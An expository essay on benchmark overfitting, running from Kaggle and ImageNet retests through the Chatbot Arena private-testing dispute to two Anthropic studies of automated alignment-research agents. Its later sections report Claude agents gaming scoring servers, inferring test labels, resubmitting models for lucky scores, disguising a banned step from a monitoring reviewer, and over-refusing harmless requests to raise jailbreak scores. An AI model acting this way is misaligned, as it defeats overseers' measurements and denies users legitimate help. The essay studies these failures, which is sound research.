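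Running a separate Ladder for each team also assumes that nobody has several accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter alternative with one Ladder for each rank, so that an entry must beat another by some margin to take its place. This would suit a contest in which contributors copy one another, since their lucky gains build up across accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that lets contributors overfit severely when the feedback set is small.

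Blum and Hardt also reran a finished Kaggle contest on photo quality, in which 200 teams had made 1,830 submissions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method. This is good evidence that the Ladder would have done the contestants little harm, but it doesn't show a benefit, because there had been hardly any overfitting to prevent.

### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle's format makes it easy to check whether that contest was typical. Kaggle divides each test set at random into a public and a private part, mixes the items together and releases them without labels. Contributors predict the labels of all the items, but until the contest closes they see only their score on the public part. The score on the private part then decides the winners. The public part therefore serves as a feedback set, and the private part as a final test drawn in the same way.

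*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It looked most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In 33 of these, public and private scores rose together. If contributors had been fitting their entries to the public labels, private scores would have levelled off while public scores kept rising. The exception was a contest on recognising surfaces from robot sensor data, whose organisers confirmed that their data split was not truly random.

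An overall trend can hide gaps between public and private scores among the best entries, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of entries by public score. Of the four largest contests, two showed almost no gap. In the third, on predicting insurance purchases, the best entries' public scores were about one point higher than their private scores. In the fourth, on speech recognition, their private scores were about one point better. Two smaller contests had substantial gaps, and both had very little independent data. One had a public set of 90 items, and the other had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

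The study does contain some signs of adaptive reuse. For each entry, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the same mistakes would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Improbably large gaps were most common among the top 10%, less common among all entries and least common among each team's first submission, the order expected from adaptive reuse. However, some test sets had around 200,000 items, enough to make a tiny gap statistically significant. Many entries also used the same standard software, so the same gap may appear many times. Contributors probably fitted their work to the public scores a little, but the effect was usually less than one point of accuracy.

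A later survey, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), likewise finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, but it also shows contests with large gaps between the two.

Kaggle's rules made heavy drift unlikely. The prizes depended on the private score, so a contributor who inflated the public one gained only a temporary lead. Kaggle also limited how often people could submit, and the average team in the photo contest made nine submissions in total. Because these contests had a final test and slow feedback, their results are much weaker evidence about leaderboards where people compete for the public score itself.

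### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Academic benchmarks had no private test data. ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) and CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten categories) were public for about a decade, and researchers routinely tuned their models on the same images they used to report results. To measure how much this had distorted the results, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could.

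For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr, where the originals came from, that were uploaded at around the same time. Paid online workers checked the labels under nearly the same instructions as before. For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew new images from the larger collection used for the original, and two of them did the labelling that students had done the first time. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images and the new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000. They then tested published models on both sets, from methods that predated modern neural networks to the best models of the time.

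| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
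| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts: the effect of adapting models to the old test images, any difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and sampling error. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point either way, so it can't explain much. To separate the other two, they compared older models with newer ones. The newer models lost less accuracy, but they should have lost more if adaptation were the cause, because they came after more years of tuning on the same images. Each additional point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the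 new ImageNet set.

Much of the advantage that slopes above 1 suggest for newer models comes from percentages being compressed near 100%. On a harder set of images, a gain from 90% to 95% can easily become a gain from 78% to 87%. To correct for this, Recht and colleagues also use a probit scale, which converts each percentage into a position on a normal curve. On this scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main table all lose between 0.42 and 0.47, with no trend from the weakest to the strongest, as one would expect if the new images were simply harder. The eight ImageNet models lose between 0.31 and 0.36. The stronger ones lose slightly more, which could reflect a little overfitting, but the difference is close to sampling error.

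Small choices in building a test set can greatly change its difficulty. Recht and colleagues made three correctly labeled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. Workers had looked at grids of images and selected those that belonged to a given category, and the sets differed only in how many workers had selected each image. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set with the least agreement and rose by 2.1 points on the set with the most. This 14-point difference is about as large as the range in accuracy across nearly all the neural networks in the study.

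It does not fully explain the drop. Recht and colleagues designed the hardest of these sets to match the original images in how often workers selected them, and models still lost almost 12 points on it. Their leading hypothesis is that the new images are harder. They also point out that adaptation could have caused about the same drop in accuracy for every model, which their comparison between old and new models would not detect.

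Researchers have offered two explanations for why years of competition did so little damage. Blum and Hardt had suggested that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it, because people who only pay attention when a new model clearly beats the old best get little information from small differences in the score. Recht and colleagues add that researchers could only submit models that standard training methods produce, which are far fewer than all possible sets of answers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* later reported that leading models make similar predictions, which fits this second explanation. Recht and colleagues found little reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

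Both depend on human researchers choosing which results to follow up, as they did in the 2010s. An agent that keeps every change that raises the score, however slightly, isn't following an informal Ladder. An agent that writes its own programs can also submit something no standard training method would produce, such as a list of answers.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 as an academic project. A visitor types a request, two anonymous language models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from pairwise results. A language model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them. Visitors keep supplying new requests, so there is no fixed test set to memorise. The leaderboard soon became an important reference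 for the press and the industry, and a company with a new model had much to gain from a high position.

In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 family of models. An "experimental" version of one of them, Maverick, had reached second place on the leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the version they could download did not give the long, expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes. The site's operators, by then called LMArena, published over 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

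Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the problem went well beyond one model. They combined data from several sources, covering about two million votes, 243 models and 42 companies and institutions from January 2024 to April 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model to visitors less often than rival models.

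Their main finding is that companies could enter several versions of an unreleased model under false names, see the scores and publish only the version they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic groups. Nobody outside a company could see how many versions it had tried, so readers could not adjust for the luck in its best score.

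To measure the effect, they submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling the operators. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Then they submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

They also simulated how much a company could gain by testing more versions, but the paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile. In one place, 10 versions raise the best score by about 100 points, and in another, 20 versions raise it by about 50.

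The other part of the case is that companies receive the requests visitors send to their models and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of votes, compared with at most 3.3% for the small company Reka. Private versions also collect data. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

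To measure the effect of Arena data, they trained one model several times with different amounts of it. On ArenaHard, a fixed test of 500 requests resembling those on the site, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. They saw limited benefits on other tasks. If the research aim is general usefulness, a large improvement on requests like the site's with little improvement elsewhere is a sign of drift.

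### The operators' reply

LMArena answered point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its strongest objection is to the 100-point figure, which comes from a simulation that draws the quality of each version from a normal distribution. The result depends on how wide the researchers chose to make that distribution. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes and shrinks to zero as new votes come in after release.

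It is right that the 100 points were not observed on the site, but its own figure is low partly because it assumes so many votes. In Cohere's test of identical copies, the 95% intervals were about 21 points either way. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. New votes would still reduce that excess, but by then a company that announced a high rank on launch day would already have had the publicity.

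LMArena also objects that the scores of the two identical copies have overlapping intervals, so the difference between them is ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but Singh and colleagues never claimed that one copy was better. They showed that the noise was large enough to move a model past four others, and a company that can discard its unlucky scores benefits from that noise.

The dispute about open models' share of the votes is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models raises their estimate to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. The data is still concentrated at the top, with Google and OpenAI together receiving about as much as all the open models combined. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

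LMArena is correct that ArenaHard, the benchmark used in the training experiment, is not Chatbot Arena. ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the doubled win rate doesn't measure a gain in human votes. The experiment makes it plausible that access to data helps on Chatbot Arena, but doesn't show how much.

In its reply, LMArena points out that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any company could test models under them as far as capacity allowed. It had also helped Cohere test nine models. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that companies may test several versions. The general policy was therefore public, but the permission to test several versions, which mattered most here, was not clearly written down. Whatever LMArena intended, large companies tested unreleased models far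 more than anyone else did.

LMArena had first responded publicly that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, which prevents the company from simply reporting its highest score. Willison objected that a company can still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. In its longer reply, LMArena defends the practice on the grounds that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

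This is the main disagreement, and new votes don't settle it. They remove the luck from a winning score, but they come from the same kind of visitor. If those visitors prefer long and cheerful answers, a company that tests 27 versions will find the one that suits them best, and that version will keep its high score when new votes are cast. Whether that counts as progress depends on how well a quick vote between two answers reflects what people need from a model. The customised Maverick suggests that these votes don't always reflect those needs.

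The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Its current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, compares with the five recommendations of Singh and colleagues as follows:

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Companies receive the scores of unreleased models privately and may withdraw the models |
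| Set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time | Several versions allowed, as far as capacity permits |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models, for example when newer or cheaper ones are better |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list of retired models |

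Arena adopted the last recommendation in full. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had effectively disappeared from the site, while its official list named only 47. Arena also marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until it collects enough new votes after the model's release. If a model goes on the leaderboard shortly before its public release, the company has to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. These rules address lucky scores and substitutions like Meta's. Arena still allows private selection, and readers of the leaderboard still can't see how many versions a company tried.

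### What a ranking can still tell

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the reusable holdout, the Ladder and the Kaggle study, now argues that model rankings on a benchmark are more trustworthy than the scores. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians said test sets should stay locked away, but researchers put them on the internet, and the field advanced anyway. Hardt (2026), *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book published in October, examines why this worked. An earlier article of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives the main argument.

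His evidence includes the rebuilt ImageNet test, on which models scored lower but kept the same order. Model rankings on CIFAR-10 also largely agree with those on ImageNet, and ImageNet rankings carry over to many other image datasets. Researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of noisy web images, and when they trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

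The models in this comparison often differed by several points, so the agreement is less helpful for ranking models with similar scores. On the new ImageNet set, the models that had ranked first and fourth reversed their order, and their new accuracies were equal to the first decimal place. When many scores are close, as at the top of SWE-bench Verified, a ranking that is reliable over a range of ten points can still fail to show which model is first.

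Hardt also thinks that language models have weakened the conditions that made rankings reliable. Developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, so outsiders don't know which models have already been trained on material similar to the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing, to remove differences in preparation. Many benchmarks now combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. Rankings that combine more varied tasks are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

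The hardest problem in his account arises when models become better than the people who grade them. Language models used as judges have their own biases, including a preference for their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for these biases with a small number of reliable human labels. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has proved that when a benchmark is made harder as models improve, progress can stall after a few rounds.

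Quanta Magazine interviewed him about the book in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which sums up his view of current benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Benjamin Recht, a co-author of the ImageNet study, argues more broadly in *Benchmarking Culture* that machine learning has no foundation apart from evaluation, and that once people declare a metric, "everything becomes optimization".

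## Nine Claude agents and one supervision score

Hardt's worry about models that outgrow their graders is also a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves, and some of their guidance will be wrong. Nobody can test this directly yet, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained a large language model, standing in for the more capable system, on labels from a smaller model, which stood in for the people and made mistakes. Researchers who study this *weak-to-strong supervision* look for training methods that bring out the larger model's ability despite the errors in the labels.

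In April 2026, researchers working with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave the problem to nine AI agents. The agents' shared score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues had introduced. It combines three accuracies, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out. Researchers train the weak model on correct labels and test it. They train the strong model on the weak model's labels and test that. Finally they train the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. The formula is

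PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test examples right and the strong model gets 80% right when trained on correct labels. A student that learns from the teacher and gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.23. A student that gets 79.4% right has a PGR of 0.97.

The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copies its teacher perfectly, including the mistakes, has a PGR of 0. To score higher, it has to disagree with the teacher where the teacher is wrong. Burns and colleagues found that with long training, some students began to copy the teacher's errors and their true accuracy fell. This is a small case of Goodhart's law within the problem itself.

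Dividing by the gap also magnifies small differences in accuracy. In the example, one point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05. If the gap were only five points, it would change PGR by 0.2, and luck on a few test examples could be mistaken for a discovery.

### The agents and their scoring server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the freely downloadable models Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The gap between them was large, the teacher did better than chance, and a training run took less than two hours. They built three datasets, each with an ordinary test and an *out-of-distribution* test, whose examples come from a different source or have a different difficulty.

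| Dataset | What the model judges | Training and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two answers is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

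The researchers tried to remove obvious shortcuts in advance. In the code dataset, for example, correct and incorrect programs were equally common at every difficulty level, so a model could not guess the label from difficulty alone.

Each of the nine agents was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, upload their code to a common store and download one another's. They also had working code for the existing methods. The correct labels stayed on a remote server. An agent could send its predictions to the server any number of times and get back a PGR each time.

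The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction and prescribed nothing else. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing had given worse results because it led agents to run full experiments before they had checked the assumption behind an idea. Without that sequence, agents tended to run a small test first. Wen and colleagues base this on their development logs and did not confirm it at full scale.

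### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the authors had first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat dataset, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison is uneven because the two people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the known methods already implemented. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The 0.97 is also the highest of many scores on the same test data, so it is partly due to luck. The result is good evidence that agents can raise a well-defined score quickly and cheaply, but much weaker evidence of how they compare with researchers who have the same time and freedom.

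Luck probably explains only a small part of the rise. If the teacher and the ceiling are 20 points apart, the lucky gain of 3.5 points in the earlier case of 200 random seeds would add roughly 0.17 to the PGR. Going from 0.23 to 0.97 takes almost 15 points. Repeated rounds of selection could make the lucky gain larger, but several of the agents' methods also have a plausible reason to work.

One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches inside the strong model, without labels, for a signal that separates better answers from worse ones. It gives more weight to training examples where this signal agrees with the weak teacher, then rewards the student for keeping the same preference when the two answers swap places. It averages 16 random seeds to reduce the effect of luck, which picking the best seed would exploit. A much simpler method, with a PGR of 0.68, trains first on the half of the examples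 the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate.

Wen and colleagues also tracked how complicated the methods became, since a method that combines twenty tricks is likely to suit only one dataset. Complexity rose with the PGR at first, then levelled off while the PGR kept rising. This makes it less likely that the late gains came from adding special cases, though even a simple method can fit the quirks of one test.

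### Shortcuts, lucky seeds and inferred labels

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with weak supervision. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On the code dataset, agents grouped programs by which language model had probably written them and worked out which groups were mostly correct. Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them to get the answers.

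The researchers wanted to study how a student can learn from a teacher that makes mistakes, but these entries got their labels by running the programs and didn't use the teacher. Running a program is a sensible way to find out whether it works, and the resulting labels could be perfectly accurate. But people who supervise a more capable system will often have no such independent way to check its answers, so a method that relies on one doesn't help with the problem the dataset was meant to represent.

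Agents also exploited the scoring server. In an extreme case, one tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Lucky gains can build up this way, as they do when contributors copy a leading entry. Agents also inferred some test labels from changes in their scores, a practical version of the leakage that Blum and Hardt analysed for Kaggle.

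Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reported that the team had detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so the score of 0.97 should not include any they recognised. Heavy selection among legitimate methods is harder to disqualify. Wen and colleagues concede that with unlimited scoring their nominal test set had become a validation set, meaning data that researchers consult while improving a model. The set included the out-of-distribution examples, so the agents were getting feedback on those too.

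Researchers often use out-of-distribution tests to expose shortcuts, on the assumption that a pattern peculiar to the training data will be missing elsewhere. In mathematics and code the shortcuts survived, because the tests changed the source and difficulty of the problems but kept the regularities that the agents were using. The most common answer to an AIME problem can still be the right one. On harder programming problems, an agent can still run the programs, and the language models that write the most reliable code may be the same ones as before.

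Limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was extremely tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same hacks.

Part of the reason is that the gain from luck grows slowly with the number of submissions, so cutting them from 1,000 to 100 removes less than a quarter of it. Dataset shortcuts depend even less on the number of submissions, because an agent can search the unlabelled examples for patterns indefinitely and use the server only to confirm what it finds. A cap of ten submissions restricts this, but it also removes most of the feedback that makes autoresearch fast.

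### Moving the methods to new data

The researchers ran the main search on chat preferences because that dataset had been the hardest to hack. They reserved mathematics and code for testing whether methods from the chat search would work elsewhere. They tested two of these methods, allowing changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods' components.

The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much worse for code than for mathematics.

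These results are better evidence of progress than the original 0.97, because the chat search could not have fitted the methods to mathematics or code. They also show that the chat score overstated the methods' general value, since the best method closed almost all of the gap on chat but less than half of it on code. The two methods kept the same ranking, but a comparison of only two methods is weak evidence that rankings are more trustworthy than scores.

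The team also tried a method in Anthropic's production training system, on a chat dataset with the much larger model Claude Sonnet 4. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise.

Wen and colleagues blame the signal that the method depends on. The method estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and then relies on the strong model's own preference between the two answers. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model for a single-letter choice between answers A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first, or measuring its preference in a richer way, might have worked better. The explanation is reasonable, but they had not tested it. The second method failed on code for a similar reason, which suggests that relying on the strong model's initial judgement is a weakness of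 more than one of these methods.

The published accounts differ on which method the team tried in production. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' "most effective", while the technical report describes a method with a PGR of 0.78 on chat, well below the record. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* followed the announcement and reported that the winning method's effect vanished in production. If the technical report is right, nobody had yet tried the winning method in production. The trial covers only one method and one way of reading the model's preferences, so it is weak evidence against the other methods.

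Wen and colleagues still draw from it the general lesson that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on, and work elsewhere only if the same features are present. They advise future teams to let agents work on several domains and datasets during the search, then test the results on new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed this advice in a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deceiving users or giving in to *jailbreaks* (requests worded to get round a model's safety training). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. Each method had about half an hour of training on one processor.

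Every failure had three to five feedback benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the trained model had closed, a measure much like the PGR. The shared score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 62% but a geometric mean of 34%. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the score is zero.

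Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and saw none of the test examples, so they could no longer change one answer at a time and watch the score. A monitoring program read their code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, so it could not invent a justification after seeing the result.

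For each failure, the researchers kept another benchmark under a separate user account, where the agents could not read it. The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the feedback benchmarks.

| Failure | Gap closed on feedback benchmarks | What the hidden benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | A different incentive to deceive |
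| Prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in data) | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen kind of jailbreak |
| Social bias | 60% | A two-person scene and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation absent from the feedback data |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination (unsupported claims) | 40% | Checking summaries |
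| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pushback |

The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods the team selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, so at least part of the improvement was real. But beating an untrained model is a modest standard, and it does not show that 96% or even 26% of the gap would close elsewhere. Some of the hidden benchmarks were also closely related to the feedback ones, such as new games from the same collection.

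The team used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it is a slightly less independent test of the ones they chose. Their final test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents a situation and talks to the model under test. A language model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The selected methods improved on the untrained models in almost every comparison.

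### Score gains that the audit did not match

Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two of the failures, to see whether methods with higher scores also did better in the audit.

| Model | Audit rating for deception | Audit rating for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
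| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in audit results came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. Above the middle, the score kept rising but the audit results hardly changed. For deception, the median method and the winner were statistically indistinguishable. The lowest-ranked method was worse for deception than no training, even though its score was above zero.

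Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. Further general improvement may not have been possible using the feedback benchmarks, or the small models may already have been about as safe as half an hour of training could make them. The returns may also be steady on a logarithmic scale and only look flat on an ordinary one. If either of the first two explanations is right, the late gains would be drift of the kind that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak, in which optimisation wastes effort but does no harm. Four methods on each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

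The score and the audit disagreed more clearly in another experiment, in which the researchers repeated two searches but admitted only methods that a language model judged surprising. On sycophancy, the winner of the repeated search closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% for the original winner, but it did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, both winners closed 41% of the gap, but the one from the repeated search was far safer in the audit. These are single runs, but the shared score would not have led an organiser to the safer method in either case.

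Drift was much greater when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. One team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on its benchmark, but its method closed 2.0% and −11.9% on two other benchmarks for the same failure. The method closed 69.4% on the benchmark that the main study had reserved as the hidden test, so an organiser who relied on that test alone would have concluded that the method worked generally. A single hidden benchmark can therefore fail to reveal the problem, depending on which one the organisers reserve.

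Three more teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks, with one benchmark per team. Every team improved its score. On benchmarks they had not seen, the winners' average change in score was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

Part of the reason is that a model can avoid helping with harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, against 28.6% for those that passed. The same thing happened when agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring rejected submission reached 48.0% but refused too many harmless requests, while the best accepted one scored 21.6%. The check was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

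The main study's check on general ability was looser. A method failed only if the trained model did clearly worse on a test of knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. With samples of 200 to 300 questions, the check could miss a fall of up to 11 to 13 points, as Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its summary that the fixes improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", when it would be more accurate to say that the check found no collapse in general ability.

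After the runs, a second monitor read the records of 1,601 methods, and with its help the researchers confirmed 39 cheating attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent scored the same model again in the hope of a better result, a clear case of near-duplicate resubmission. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other attempts, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned step from the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none won. The monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning, so the true number may be higher.

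This study also compared agents with humans under unequal conditions. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea, but they could not test and revise their ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers chose. However, the agents' results were the best of about 150 noisy scores for each failure, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases them upwards.

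In a final trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, they had closed 65% of the gap to perfect safety on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The agents received the audit's ratings while they worked, so it no longer served as a final test, and the 65% may be overstated in the same way as the other feedback scores.

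All ten failures already had benchmarks or could be audited. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment work has no such clear measure. Agents doing that work could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. Another version of the August paper, titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits its claim accordingly.

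### When agents settle on the same idea

The two studies differ on whether contributors who share a score need different starting points. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each agent in a team of nine a different direction and ran another team without directions. One directed agent began with tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another began with reweighting the training data. The undirected agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas, especially *self-training*, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Their score was almost three times the human baseline but well below the directed team's 0.97.

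To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current choices, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of agents working on a family. Entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents choose the same family, 0.99 bits if five choose one family and four another, and 3.17 bits if all nine choose different families. It soon collapsed in the undirected team but not in the directed one.

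The directions had to stay vague. When Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool leaned towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded well founded did not work. Agents committed to those ideas wasted time on them after an early bad result, when they could have switched to something else.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that setting research directions was the only meaningful role left to a human in the April study. But people also designed the datasets, noticed the hacks and disqualified the entries, and the highest score would have been much less informative without that work.

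The benefit of separate directions did not reappear in August, when Chen and colleagues ran 21 teams on jailbreaks. Seven teams received no human idea, seven shared one idea among their five agents, and seven gave each agent a different idea. Giving agents different ideas raised the initial entropy to 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all three groups were near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

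This is stronger evidence than April's comparison of one team with another because it includes seven teams of each kind, though the tasks were also different. For many of the August failures, the published literature already favoured one approach, and agents read that literature before they started. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Early agreement may do little harm on a problem with a well-known solution, while in April a good method may have been harder to find without trying several directions.

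The shared forum may also push agents toward the same approach, because it shows all of them which one is leading. In a test on sycophancy, a team with the forum did better than a team without it, closing 23.3% of the gap compared with 17.1%. But Chen and colleagues ran each version only once and found larger differences than this between repeated runs of the same set-up, so the forum's effect on the score is still uncertain.

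## Fleets of agents on a leaderboard at Arcadia Impact

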